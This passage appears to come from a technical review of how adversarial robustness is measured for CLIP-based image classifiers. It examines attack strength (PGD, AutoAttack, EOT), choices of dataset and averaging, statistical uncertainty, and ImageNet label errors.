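| APT, FAP and ADAPT | ImageNet for the encoder, then 16 pictures per class | PGD-100 | 1/255 and 4/255 | 1,692 | the whole model |
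| TTC | none | PGD-10 | 1/255 and 4/255 | 1,880 | CLIP but not TTC |
| R-TPT (Liu and colleagues) | none | PGD-100 | 4/255 | 1,692 | probably only CLIP |
| CLBP, transfer test | ImageNet | PGD-10 | 1/255 | 1,692 | the whole defence, by its authors' account |
| CLBP, few-shot test | 16 pictures per class | PGD-100 | 1/255 | 1,692 | the whole defence, by its authors' account |

The sizes of the DTD test sets are partly inferred from published scores. Xing and colleagues report 40.64% for undefended CLIP, which is 764 of the 1,880 pictures in the test set released with DTD. No whole number out of 1,692, the size of CoOp's test set, rounds to that percentage. CLBP's clean accuracy of 44.86% is 759 out of 1,692, and no whole number out of 1,880 rounds to it. Liu and colleagues put both results in one table, so they compare defences on different pictures, though the effect is probably small.

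The attacker's access to the defence matters much more when comparing results. Xing and colleagues state that their attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients but not to what the user does at test time. In practice, the attacker fools plain CLIP, and TTC then tries to undo the damage. FAP's attacker had access to everything, because a learned prompt is part of the network under attack. Liu and colleagues list TTC at 38.69% and FAP at 23.96% over ten datasets, but these figures don't show that TTC is more robust, because the two attackers had different access.

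Tests of prompt tuning don't always use a fully informed attacker. AdvPT, an early method, assumes that the attacker has the model but not the prompt the user chose, according to Xing and colleagues.

### How much does a stronger attack change?

On a fixed network, AutoAttack usually gives somewhat lower scores than PGD, and it can change the ranking of the defences. Chen and colleagues ran three attacks at 4/255 on the new classes of ten datasets. The table below gives their scores as printed. These are about 9% too low because of the averaging error described earlier, but the error doesn't affect comparisons within the table.

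| Method | PGD-100 | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack | Share lost from PGD to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, hand-written prompt | 14.90% | 14.59% | 13.18% | 12% |
| APT | 9.83% | 9.45% | 8.56% | 13% |
| ADAPT | 14.41% | 13.64% | 12.59% | 13% |
| FAP | 14.98% | 13.32% | 12.19% | 19% |
| ADAPT-M | 16.45% | 14.86% | 13.79% | 16% |

FAP is ahead of TeCoA and ADAPT under PGD but behind both under AutoAttack. The two methods with prompts in the image encoder lose the largest shares of their accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack, so PGD apparently overstates their robustness slightly more than that of the others. Chen and colleagues write that their methods beat the baselines under all attacks, which is true of their combined score, which includes base classes. On new classes alone, ADAPT trails the unmodified TeCoA prompt under all three attacks.

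Papers that report AutoAttack results don't always run the same test, either. Chen and colleagues ran all four of its attacks, while Liu and colleagues ran two to save computation. With those two, Liu and colleagues report 38.95% for CLBP on DTD at 1/255, the same as its score under ten-step PGD.

#### Restarts

The changes for CLBP are much larger. Liu and colleagues ran PGD from several random starting points and counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. Going from one start to eight lowered CLBP's robust accuracy from 85.2% to 54.9% on Oxford Pets and from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD. Mądry and colleagues had found that restarts made little difference to the final loss on ordinary networks, so the drop of over a third in CLBP's robust accuracy needs explaining.

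Randomness in the defence could explain much of the drop in accuracy when the attack is restarted. CLBP draws new random views each time, so each restart gives the attack another chance to succeed by luck. If a picture that survives the first attempt has a 6% chance of failing each later one, the share that survives seven more is 0.94⁷, or 65%, even if the attack gets no better. This is almost exactly what happened on both datasets. Liu and colleagues' test doesn't separate luck from better attacks. Which of the two scores is more relevant depends on whether a real attacker gets one try or many.

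#### Attacking through the random views

A better attack on a random defence takes the randomness into account. Expectation over transformation (EOT) computes the gradient for several random draws rⱼ and follows the average:

g = (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(F(x, rⱼ), y)

F is the complete defence and m the number of draws per step. A change that works on average over many crops is harder to escape by cropping. Liu and colleagues deserve credit for running this attack on their own method. Here are their results for the version of CLBP trained on 16 pictures per class, all at 1/255, with FAP for comparison:

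| Defence and attack | DTD | Caltech101 | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLBP, no attack | 62.88% | 95.70% | 90.84% |
| CLBP, PGD-100 | 57.57% | 92.01% | 85.20% |
| CLBP, PGD-100 with eight restarts | 37.8% | not reported | 54.9% |
| CLBP, EOT with one draw per step | 22.93% | 68.64% | not reported |
| CLBP, EOT with four draws per step | 19.28% | 60.37% | not reported |
| FAP, PGD-100 | 31.33% | 67.33% | 41.00% |

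In the main comparison, CLBP leads FAP by 26 points on DTD and 25 on Caltech101. But under EOT with four draws, CLBP scores 12 points below FAP's PGD score on DTD and seven below on Caltech101. FAP is deterministic, so EOT has no random draws to average over, and ordinary PGD is a reasonable first test. AutoAttack would lower FAP's scores too but, judging by the earlier results, probably not enough to restore CLBP's lead on DTD.

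On DTD, CLBP's accuracy falls from 57.57% under ordinary PGD to 22.93% under EOT with one draw, although the two attacks should be similar on a random defence. This is probably because the ordinary test fixed the random views while computing the attack. Liu and colleagues specify that the EOT test didn't fix them. An attack tuned to one set of crops may fail on the next, which makes the defence look strong for the reason Zhu and colleagues gave.

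CLBP's dependence on the number of views supports the same conclusion. On DTD at 4/255, under ordinary PGD, its robust accuracy is 10.26% with one view, 19.44% with two and 47.21% with four. Sending the text and image information round the full loop adds only 0.9 points over running the two adapters once in sequence. The adapters do help, but most of the measured robustness disappears with only one view, although Liu and colleagues present the two-way exchange as central to the method. CLBP also reaches this 47% under a budget four times as large as the one with which EOT reduced it to 19%.

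Liu and colleagues read their EOT results differently. They conclude that the gain "is not an artefact of gradient obfuscation", meaning that CLBP doesn't merely hide useful gradients from the attacker, and they point out that it stays ahead of R-TPT in every EOT test. That is correct, and for the ImageNet-trained version the lead is large:

| EOT attack, four draws, 1/255 | DTD | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|
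| R-TPT, no training | 12.77% | 45.80% |
| CLBP, trained on ImageNet | 28.72% | 73.14% |
| R-TPT, tuned on 16 pictures per class | 17.31% | 57.44% |
| CLBP, trained on 16 pictures per class | 19.28% | 60.37% |

But staying ahead of another defence that relies on random views doesn't show that the original scores were right. In the few-shot rows, the lead on DTD is two points, or 33 images. The ranking of the two versions of CLBP also reverses under EOT, so someone choosing between them from the main tables would pick the weaker one. In the ordinary tests, training on the dataset itself appeared to raise robust accuracy on DTD from 38.95% to 57.57%, but under EOT it lowers accuracy from 28.72% to 19.28%.

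R-TPT's own scores fall just as steeply. It scored 32.8% on DTD and 82.0% on Caltech101 at a budget of 4/255, but under EOT it scores 12.77% and 45.80% at only 1/255. The two tests may use different versions of CLIP, but a smaller budget should make the attack weaker, so the ordinary attack very likely didn't pass through R-TPT's views at all. All these EOT tests use at most four draws per step, and more draws might lower the scores further, since they fell each time Liu and colleagues went from one to four.

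### Test-time defences against informed attackers

Earlier test-time defences, built for ordinary image classifiers, did badly when independent researchers attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. Francesco Croce, Sven Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested a range of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None significantly improved on the fixed network it was added to, and some made that network less robust while using more computation. Croce and colleagues still thought the approach promising and recommended more thorough tests.

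Xing and colleagues accept the point. They list it among TTC's limitations and sketch an attack that would take TTC into account. The attacker approximates the counterattack by a single step, adds it to the picture, and raises the classification loss of the result:

maximise L( f(x + δ⁰ + η · ∇‖f(x + δ⁰) − f(x)‖), y )

Here δ⁰ is the random noise TTC starts from and η is its step size. PGD can increase this loss, although each round takes more computation because PGD must differentiate through a gradient. Xing and colleagues write that this attack "may break the counterattacks", but they give no scores for it.

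An attacker could exploit the threshold more simply by looking for a picture that CLIP misclassifies and whose vector moves by more than 20% under noise. TTC would treat that picture as clean and only add noise, which leaves CLIP with 3.86% robust accuracy at 1/255. Nothing in TTC's design rules out this attack, but whether a picture can meet both conditions within one brightness level would have to be tested.

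It is still reasonable to test against an uninformed attacker. CLIP's weights are public, and someone who posts altered images online may not know which systems will read them or how those systems will process them first. Against images made to fool plain CLIP, 39% is a fair estimate of what TTC offers, and TTC needs no training and loses little clean accuracy on most datasets. The estimate will no longer be fair once the defence is common enough to be worth attacking, because TTC's code is also public and attackers can easily run it.

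## Can the choice of datasets change which method wins?

The choice of datasets can change which method wins if the methods are close. Removing one or two datasets from each of four published comparisons, recalculated below, reverses the order in three of them and cuts the winner's lead by about a third in the fourth. Most of the larger gaps in the same tables remain.

The choice of tasks can also change which language model wins. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models by their average scores on different subsets of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding suite. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top three or top five models. Dehghani and colleagues call this task selection bias. They use "benchmark lottery" more broadly, for any factor other than a better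 algorithm that can make a method look superior. Many of the models were variants of the same architecture, so their scores were probably similar and easy to reorder. The same is true of many defences for CLIP.

### What a constant answer scores

No attack can change the answer of a program that calls every picture "ramen". Its scores on a balanced dataset with K classes are therefore:

clean accuracy = robust accuracy = 1/K, at any perturbation budget

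Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet and 10% on EuroSAT, but 50% on PCAM (Patch Camelyon), which has only two classes. PCAM consists of microscope images of tissue, and the classifier has to decide whether each one shows metastases (cancer that has spread). PCAM is in the suites of Schlarmann et al. and Xing et al., but not in CoOp's 11 datasets.

CLIP can't do the PCAM task. Its clean accuracy is 52% in both papers, and none of the defences that Xing and colleagues tested gets above 53%. Under attack, however, accuracy ranges from 0.08% to 52.85% across the ten models and defences in their table. PCAM therefore has one of the widest spreads of robust accuracy in the suite, even though none of these methods can recognise what the pictures show.

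The results of Schlarmann and colleagues show how this happens. The two defended models here were trained at 4/255:

| Model | PCAM, clean | PCAM, attacked at 2/255 | PCAM, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 52.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 50.0% | 48.8% | 44.0% |
| FARE | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.2% |

On PCAM, FARE gets 502 of the 1,000 attacked pictures right at the smaller budget, and 502 again when the budget doubles. It almost certainly gives the same answer to practically every picture, and the sample happened to contain 502 pictures of that class. TeCoA scores lower because the attack can still change some of its answers, so FARE's higher score doesn't mean it is better at finding cancer. The test on PCAM was also weaker than on the other datasets, because the second of the evaluation's two attacks only works with more than two classes, and PCAM has two.

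A program that always gave the same answer would average about 5.7% on the 16 datasets of Xing and colleagues if all were balanced, with more than half of that coming from PCAM. That is higher than the averages at 4/255 for the version of FARE they trained at that budget (3.67%) and for two of their test-time defences (1.19% and 0.53%). On CoOp's 11 datasets, the same program would average only about 1.9%.

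Models can also fail this way on datasets with many classes. In Liu and colleagues' few-shot tests, AdvVP, which trains prompts for the image encoder only, has 0.97% clean accuracy and 0.93% robust accuracy on the 101 classes of UCF101. It keeps 96% of its accuracy under attack, but it is no more accurate than a model that always gives the same answer.

### Four recalculated averages

Each row below compares two methods from one published table. The averages after removal are new calculations from the per-dataset scores in those tables.

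| Comparison (first method against second) | Published average | Datasets removed | Average after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE against TeCoA, robust at 4/255 (Schlarmann and colleagues) | 32.4% to 31.9% | PCAM and EuroSAT | 32.8% to 33.1% |
| Hedge Defense against Anti-adversary, robust at 1/255 (Xing and colleagues) | 13.8% to 12.0% | PCAM | 11.7% to 12.5% |
| FAP against AdvMaPLe, clean (Liu and colleagues) | 65.3% to 64.2% | EuroSAT | 63.7% to 65.2% |
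| ADAPT against APT, robust on new classes at 4/255 (Chen and colleagues) | 15.7% to 11.0% | EuroSAT | 14.6% to 11.5% |

In the first three comparisons, the per-dataset scores average to the published figures, within rounding. The ADAPT figure is the published average with the EuroSAT score removed: (11 × 15.65 − 26.56) / 10 = 14.56.

#### FARE and TeCoA

FARE's robust accuracies at 4/255 add up to 421.9 across the 13 datasets, 6.9 points more than TeCoA's 415.0. FARE leads by 6.2 points on PCAM and by 4.5 on EuroSAT (11.1% against 6.6%). On the other 11 datasets combined, TeCoA's total is 3.8 points higher.

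PCAM can reasonably be removed because CLIP can't do the task even without an attack. The case for removing EuroSAT is weaker. Undefended CLIP classifies 62.6% of its satellite images correctly in this test, so a defence that scores near chance there has lost a real ability, and the results should show that loss. If only PCAM is removed, FARE still leads by 0.06 points.

Removing one of the 13 datasets never puts TeCoA ahead of FARE, and removing two does so for only seven of the 78 possible pairs. The fairest reading is that the two methods are about equally robust at this budget, not that TeCoA is better. Schlarmann and colleagues write only that FARE "slightly outperforms" TeCoA here.

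At 2/255, the same two models are much further apart, with FARE at 45.9% and TeCoA at 42.3%. Removing PCAM and EuroSAT raises these scores to 48.5% and 44.9%, so the gap hardly changes. FARE would still be ahead if any eight datasets were removed.

#### Hedge Defense and Anti-adversary

Anti-adversary and Hedge Defense are test-time defences built for ordinary classifiers, which Xing and colleagues adapted to CLIP. Anti-adversary changes the picture to strengthen the model's current prediction. Hedge Defense changes it to raise the loss for all classes, in the hope that the loss for the right class rises least.

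Hedge Defense averages 1.8 points higher than Anti-adversary across 16 datasets, although Anti-adversary is ahead on ten of them. The lead depends on PCAM, where Hedge Defense scores 44.74% under attack and Anti-adversary scores 4.97%. This gap of 39.8 points adds 2.5 points to the difference between their averages, so Anti-adversary would have the higher average if PCAM were left out. Without an attack, both defences score within three points of 50% on PCAM, which is about chance for a dataset with two classes.

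The paper's main result also depends partly on PCAM. TTC leads TTE, the defence that averages nine flipped and cropped views, by 5.9 points with PCAM and 3.5 without it. TTE's average varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so three runs aren't enough to be confident about a 3.5-point lead.

#### FAP and AdvMaPLe

AdvMaPLe is MaPLe trained on attacked images. With 16 training images per class, its clean accuracy is 0.1 to 3.3 points higher than FAP's on ten of the 11 datasets. But on EuroSAT, FAP scores 81.70% and AdvMaPLe 54.97%. That gap adds 2.4 points to FAP's average over the 11 datasets, which is enough to put FAP 1.1 points ahead of AdvMaPLe instead of behind it.

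This case differs from PCAM because 81.70% is far above chance and the difference is useful. FAP is the better choice for classifying satellite images. But it is worse on all the other datasets in the suite, though a reader who saw only the averages would expect it to be better on a typical one. FAP still leads in robust accuracy when EuroSAT is removed, by 1.1 points instead of 1.6.

#### ADAPT and APT

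ADAPT beats APT by 4.69 points in robust accuracy on new classes. On EuroSAT, it scores 26.56% against 5.33%, and that one dataset supplies 41% of the average gain:

(26.56 − 5.33) / 11 = 1.93, and 1.93 / 4.69 = 41%

This resembles MaPLe's gain over CoCoOp, more than a third of which came from EuroSAT. The new half of EuroSAT has five classes, so giving the same answer for every image would score about 20%. APT gets 11.95% there even without an attack. A worse prompt that made CLIP give the same answer for every satellite image would have raised APT's robust accuracy on EuroSAT to about 20% and cut ADAPT's average lead to 3.4 points.

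ADAPT is still the better method in this table, because it beats APT on all 11 datasets. Its median gain is 2.2 points, and its average gain is 3.0 points when EuroSAT is excluded.

Including EuroSAT can hurt the method that a paper proposes. ADAPT-M, the version with prompts in both encoders, scores eight points below FAP on EuroSAT's new classes. Its average lead over FAP is 1.6 points with EuroSAT and 2.5 without it. FAP is on average 0.03 points ahead of TeCoA's hand-written prompt across all 11 datasets, but half a point behind when EuroSAT is left out.

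### How much could be chance?

Even with a fixed list of datasets, a different sample of test images would give slightly different scores. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. With the 1,000 attacked images per dataset that Schlarmann and colleagues used, the margins are:

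| True accuracy | 95% margin with 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| 50% | ±3.1 points |
| 20% | ±2.5 points |
| 10% | ±1.9 points |
| 2% | ±0.9 points |

On FGVC-Aircraft, FARE's 2.6% against TeCoA's 2.1% is a difference of five images, well within the error.

An average over J datasets is more precise than a single score because the errors partly cancel:

SE of the average = (1/J) · √( Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / nⱼ )

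For FARE and TeCoA at 4/255, this gives a standard error of 0.36 points each. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.36² + 0.36²) = 0.51 points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.0 point, which is larger than FARE's lead of 0.5 points.

The two models' errors are probably not independent, because both models were presumably tested on the same pictures, and a picture that is easy for one is likely to be easy for the other. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calculate that a correlation of 0.5 between two similar models cuts the standard error of their difference to about 70% of what it would be if they were independent. The margin would then be about 0.7 points, still larger than the lead. At 2/255, FARE's lead of 3.6 points is far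 larger than either margin.

Researchers who have the individual predictions can use bootstrapping instead of guessing the correlation. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, recalculate both averages, and do this many times. If they draw the same images for both models, the spread of the differences takes the correlation into account. Longjohn and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of checking whether the models' 95% intervals overlap, because they can overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. The interval to look at is the one for the difference.

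Bootstrapping treats the trained models as fixed, so it doesn't account for the random choice of 16 training images per class, which affects learned prompts considerably. It also can't show how the results would have differed with other datasets.

Treating the 13 datasets as a random sample of those researchers might have used gives a rough estimate of how much the choice of datasets matters. FARE's advantage at 4/255 varies from +6.2 points on PCAM to −4.5 on Oxford Pets. With that much variation, its average lead of 0.5 points has a 95% margin of error of about 2.0 points, twice the margin from the sampling of images. At 2/255, the lead is 3.6 points, with a margin of 2.3. These margins are probably too narrow, if anything, because the datasets are not really a random sample and several are closely related, such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Testing on more images per dataset would reduce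 only the uncertainty from sampling images, which is the smaller of the two.

Longjohn and colleagues also propose a Bayesian model that adjusts noisy scores from small test sets using prior information, but their own example shows that the prior can largely determine the result. On one of three tasks, which has only 200 questions, model B is truly better than model A, at 52.5% against 50%. Bootstrapping can't separate the models, while the Bayesian analysis correctly ranks B higher. However, they gave the analysis a prior equivalent to 4,000 answers per task, which already put B at 52.5% and A at 50%.

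### Other ways to combine the scores

FARE and TeCoA at 4/255 make a good test case for other methods, because the result is so close. These are all calculated from the same 13 scores:

| Method | TeCoA | FARE | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 31.9% | 32.4% | FARE |
| Median | 34.2% | 30.9% | TeCoA |
| Geometric mean | 22.1% | 23.9% | FARE |
| Chance-adjusted average | 25.5% | 26.5% | FARE |
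| Chance-adjusted, negative scores set to zero | 26.7% | 26.5% | TeCoA |
| Datasets won | 5 | 8 | FARE |

#### Adjusting for chance

The obvious response to the constant-answer problem is to subtract what a constant answer would score and rescale the rest:

adjusted score = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here a is the accuracy. A classifier that always gives the same answer now scores 0, and a perfect one still scores 1. Longjohn and colleagues describe how BIG-bench, a large suite of language tasks, uses a general version of this formula with a lower and an upper limit for each task.

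Correcting for chance makes the PCAM problem worse. Subtracting 1/K lowers both models' scores equally, but dividing by 1 − 1/K then enlarges the difference between them, doubling it on a two-class dataset. TeCoA's 44.0% on PCAM becomes −12.0%, FARE's 50.2% becomes 0.4%, and FARE's average lead over all 13 datasets grows from 0.5 points to 1.0.

The formula works for ordinary tests, where few models do much worse than chance. In robustness tests, scores far below chance are common because an attacker can push accuracy to zero. Setting negative scores to zero fixes this problem. PCAM then contributes almost nothing, and TeCoA leads by 0.2 points. The change also puts Anti-adversary 0.8 points ahead of Hedge Defense, the same order as when PCAM is removed.

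Setting below-chance scores to zero hides differences between models. A model that keeps 9% accuracy on EuroSAT gets the same score as one that keeps none. The rule also slightly favours models that always give the same answer, because sampling error can raise their scores above zero but can't lower them below it. These faults are small compared with rewarding a model whose output doesn't depend on the image.

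A simpler rule would be to leave out any dataset on which undefended CLIP has roughly chance accuracy on unattacked images. This would exclude PCAM and keep EuroSAT. Researchers can apply the rule before they test any defence, so they can't use it to favour a particular method.

#### Ranks and votes

Another approach is to rank the methods on each dataset and average the ranks, so that a 40-point gap on one dataset counts only as a difference in rank. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) does this for a suite of vision tasks because their metrics have different units, and warns that an overall ranking loses nuance. Accuracies all have the same unit, so the paper's main reason for using ranks doesn't apply here.

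Ranks don't show how large a win is. FARE beats TeCoA on eight of the 13 datasets, but two of those wins, on Flowers102 and STL-10, are by one image out of 1,000. By rank, AdvMaPLe beats FAP 10–1 in clean accuracy, but this doesn't show the 27-point gap that would matter most to a user with satellite images.

Average ranks also depend on which other methods are in the table, so a paper could change the order of two old methods by adding a new baseline. Suppose that A beats B on two datasets and B beats A on a third, so A has the better average rank. If the table also includes two weak methods that come last on the first two datasets but finish between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, and B's are 2, 2 and 1. B then has the better average, although neither A nor B has changed.

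Combining rankings from several datasets into one overall ranking is a voting problem, with the datasets as voters and the methods as candidates. By Arrow's theorem, no voting rule based on rankings can always satisfy a few reasonable conditions together when there are three or more candidates. One such condition is that adding a candidate should not change the order of two others.

Researchers have nevertheless tried many voting rules on benchmarks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) lists several, including the Borda count, which is equivalent to average ranks when every method has a score on every dataset, and Kemeny's rule, which selects the ranking that disagrees least with the individual ones. The paper looks for cases in which Arrow's problem doesn't arise, because all the rankings fit a single underlying order of the models. It also cites Zhang and Hardt (2024), who used Arrow's theorem to identify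 a trade-off between diversity and stability in suites of tasks. Zhou and colleagues chose CoOp's datasets for their diversity, which probably makes the rankings somewhat less stable.

#### Geometric means

In *How Not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) object to the plain average because it treats tasks of different difficulty and size alike. They re-rank language models with geometric and harmonic means, which penalise a very low score on any task.

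For attacked images, a geometric mean gives the least reliable scores too much influence because it depends on ratios. On FGVC-Aircraft, FARE classifies 26 images correctly and TeCoA 21, a ratio of 1.24, which helps FARE more than its ratio of 1.14 on PCAM. A single score of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, and zeros are common on FGVC-Aircraft.

#### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Authors could recalculate the average without each dataset in turn and report the smallest and largest lead. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed two of the four cases, in which Hedge Defense's lead depends on PCAM and FAP's depends on EuroSAT. It would also have shown that ADAPT's lead shrinks but remains.

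Leaving out one dataset at a time wouldn't have reversed the first case, because FARE still leads whichever one is removed. But its lead varies from 0.06 to 0.95 points, which would at least have been a warning. Leaving out one dataset also changes little when several are alike. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both use ImageNet's class names, and TeCoA does better on both, so removing one still leaves the other.

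An author can also cheat by removing datasets after seeing the results. One who wants TeCoA to win can remove PCAM and EuroSAT, and one who wants FARE to win by more can remove ImageNet-Sketch and Oxford Pets. Reporting all the removals avoids this.

#### Printing every score

These recalculations are possible only because all four papers here provide a full per-dataset table, which lets readers use any of these methods. But few readers will redo the sums, and abstracts usually give only the average or the best gains.

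Comparing two methods on many datasets makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. If the methods were equal on 13 independent datasets, there would be about a 49% chance of at least one difference outside its 95% margin (1 − 0.95¹³). When authors single out the datasets where their method does best, some of those wins are likely to be luck.

### The case for the plain average

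None of the alternatives is clearly better than the plain average as a headline number. The average is easy to check and to recompute without a given dataset. Adding a new method never changes how the average ranks the old ones. It also gives large wins more weight than small ones, which is usually right when every score is a percentage of images.

Any weighting of the datasets is arbitrary, including equal weights. Weighting by number of test images would give ImageNet 37% of the total weight in CoOp's suite and DTD about 1%. Dehghani and colleagues object that averaging favours all-round models over specialists, which may not be what a user wants. Rewarding all-round performance is reasonable for a general-purpose model like CLIP. For someone with one particular use in mind, the result on the dataset closest to that use is a better guide than the average.

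Using a fixed set of datasets and a fixed way of averaging the results also leaves researchers less room to favor their own method. Dehghani and colleagues warn that in fields without agreed benchmarks, researchers can choose tasks that suit their method. CoOp's 11 datasets are an imperfect choice, but most researchers who now use them didn't select them.

When the gap between two methods is large, how the scores are combined hardly matters. In Schlarmann and colleagues' table, with both models trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255, TeCoA beats FARE by 6.5 points and is ahead on every dataset except PCAM. TTC is more robust than both Hedge Defense and Anti-adversary on all 16 datasets. In the few-shot test, CLBP beats FAP on all 11 datasets, by between 7 and 44 points, so no choice among those datasets could reverse the result. The choice of attack still matters, though, because CLBP's accuracy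 on DTD under EOT is lower than FAP's under ordinary PGD.

Training can also matter more than the choice of datasets. Xing and colleagues trained their own versions of TeCoA and FARE, using smaller images and fewer attack steps, and tested them at 1/255. Their TeCoA beats their FARE on all 16 datasets, averaging 26.5% against 20.0%. Schlarmann and colleagues' FARE, trained at 4/255, beats their TeCoA on 11 of 13 datasets when both are attacked at 2/255. The ranking is therefore reversed between the two papers, even though it is consistent across most or all of the datasets within each.

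## Do label errors and CLIP's training data distort the scores?

Some test images are mislabelled, and CLIP's training data may have included some of the test images or many like them. Label errors lower nearly every method's score, but they change the ranking mainly when one model has learned ImageNet's labelling patterns and another hasn't. CLIP's exposure to such images raises the scores of everything built on it, usually without changing the ranking, but it limits what a test on "new" classes can measure, because CLIP may already have seen those classes.

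### How many of ImageNet's labels are wrong?

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that the workers who checked ImageNet's labels saw only one proposed name for each picture, with no alternatives. A school bus could therefore pass as a "passenger car", an error that Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found in *Are we done with ImageNet?*

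In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a trained network's predictions to flag 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as suspicious. Five crowd workers then saw each flagged image with its original label and the network's suggestion. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the set, fewer than three workers chose the original label alone. Experts also checked a sample that included unflagged images and found a problem with 16% of the unflagged ones. This raised the estimated share of images with problems in the whole set to nearly 20%.

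That 20% includes many images whose original label is right but which also fit a second label. A calculation from the experts' published percentages puts these at roughly 9% of images, and images with a wrong label at about another 9%.

The most thorough audit of the three is the most recent. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators, gave them related classes in groups, and showed them suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. Their image counts divide that share into three parts:

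- 5.5% of images have one valid label, and it isn't the original one.
- 2.8% have several valid labels, none of them the original.
- 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

A third of all images have more than one valid label, whereas earlier audits put that share between 11% and 22%. The share depends on how thoroughly annotators search each image. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, but some were only a few dozen pixels across, so they then asked only for objects a person notices immediately. Earlier audits also disagree about individual images. Kisel and colleagues found that more than one study had reviewed 57% of the validation images, but the studies agreed on only 33% of all validation images.

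ImageNet's label errors are concentrated in certain classes. Of the 50 validation images labelled "black-footed ferret", one shows that species and 40 show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. All the "canoe" images show kayaks. Such errors especially affect zero-shot models, which rely on the class name alone. Kisel and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP, classified 48% of these images correctly when the class was named "canoe" and 100% when it was named "kayak".

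### How a wrong label enters robust accuracy

Suppose a picture of a school bus is labeled "passenger car", and CLIP classifies it as "school bus". CLIP is right, but the test counts its answer as an error before any attack begins. Testers who attack only images where the model's prediction matches the label will skip this one, but it still counts against robust accuracy. Testers who attack every image will run PGD with the wrong label, so the attack is meant to move CLIP away from "passenger car", which it hadn't predicted.

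Let e be the share of mislabelled images, r a model's robust accuracy on the correctly labelled ones, and m the share of mislabelled images on which it gives the wrong label under attack. Then

measured robust accuracy = (1 − e) · r + e · m

At the rate that Volkov and colleagues found, a test of 1,000 images would have 120 wrong labels. Under attack, defence A might be right on 40% of the correctly labelled images and defence B on 37.5%. If neither defence's predictions ever match a wrong label (m = 0), they are marked right on 352 and 330 images, or 35.2% and 33.0%. Both scores are too low, and A's lead shrinks from 2.5 points to 2.2, but A still ranks above B.

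B can overtake A only by matching the dataset's wrong label on at least 23 more of the 120 mislabelled images than A does. That is unlikely if both defences were trained on the same data, but more plausible if only B learned from ImageNet's labels.

### Models that learn ImageNet's habits

Beyer and colleagues showed that classifiers pick up ImageNet's labeling habits. Most pictures of a desktop computer also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that named one of the valid labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two strong classifiers matched it 71% of the time, so they had evidently learned which label ImageNet tends to use.

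To measure how much this matters, Beyer and colleagues collected new labels. Models proposed the candidates, five people judged each one, and any label that passed this review counted as correct. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

Volkov and colleagues' results show who gains from better labels. They scored ten models on both sets of labels, leaving out images with no ImageNet object. The top two and bottom three kept their places, but the five in the middle changed order:

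| Model | Learned from | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 87.07% (3rd) | 88.23% (5th) |
| SigLIP2-g | image-text pairs | 86.74% (4th) | 88.99% (3rd) |
| DINOv3 | ImageNet labels, after other training | 86.49% (5th) | 87.69% (7th) |
| SigLIP2 | image-text pairs | 85.82% (6th) | 88.43% (4th) |
| SigLIP | image-text pairs | 84.87% (7th) | 87.86% (6th) |

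Whenever two models swap places in the ranking, a CLIP-like model overtakes one trained on ImageNet's labels. Scores rise partly because any valid label now counts as correct, but that rule applies to all the models.

The original labels probably also favour TeCoA, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, over FARE, which was not. This bias is unlikely to explain all of TeCoA's 11-point lead in robust accuracy at 4/255. Volkov and colleagues found that new labels moved the SigLIP models by at most three points relative to the supervised ones, but the comparison is rough because they did not attack the images.

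Northcutt and colleagues report a larger reversal on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which the workers agreed on a different label. Of the 34 models tested, the best fell to 29th place on these images and the worst, ResNet-18, rose to first, although correcting the labels left the overall ranking largely unchanged. Some reversal is inevitable, because a model that matches the old label on these images must miss the new one. The network that suggested the new labels, a ResNet-50, also came second. The result is good evidence that strong models learn label errors, but it does little to show that weak models classify images more accurately.

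#### Duplicates and the shifted versions

Kisel and colleagues found that 797 validation images also occur in ImageNet's training set, pixel for pixel. These duplicates lower the scores because each has a different label in the training set. Removing all exact duplicates raised OpenCLIP's accuracy from 84.61% to 85.32% and that of EfficientNetV2, which was trained on ImageNet, from 85.56% to 86.57%. Another 269 validation images have near-duplicates in the training set, mostly with matching labels, and removing them barely changed the scores.

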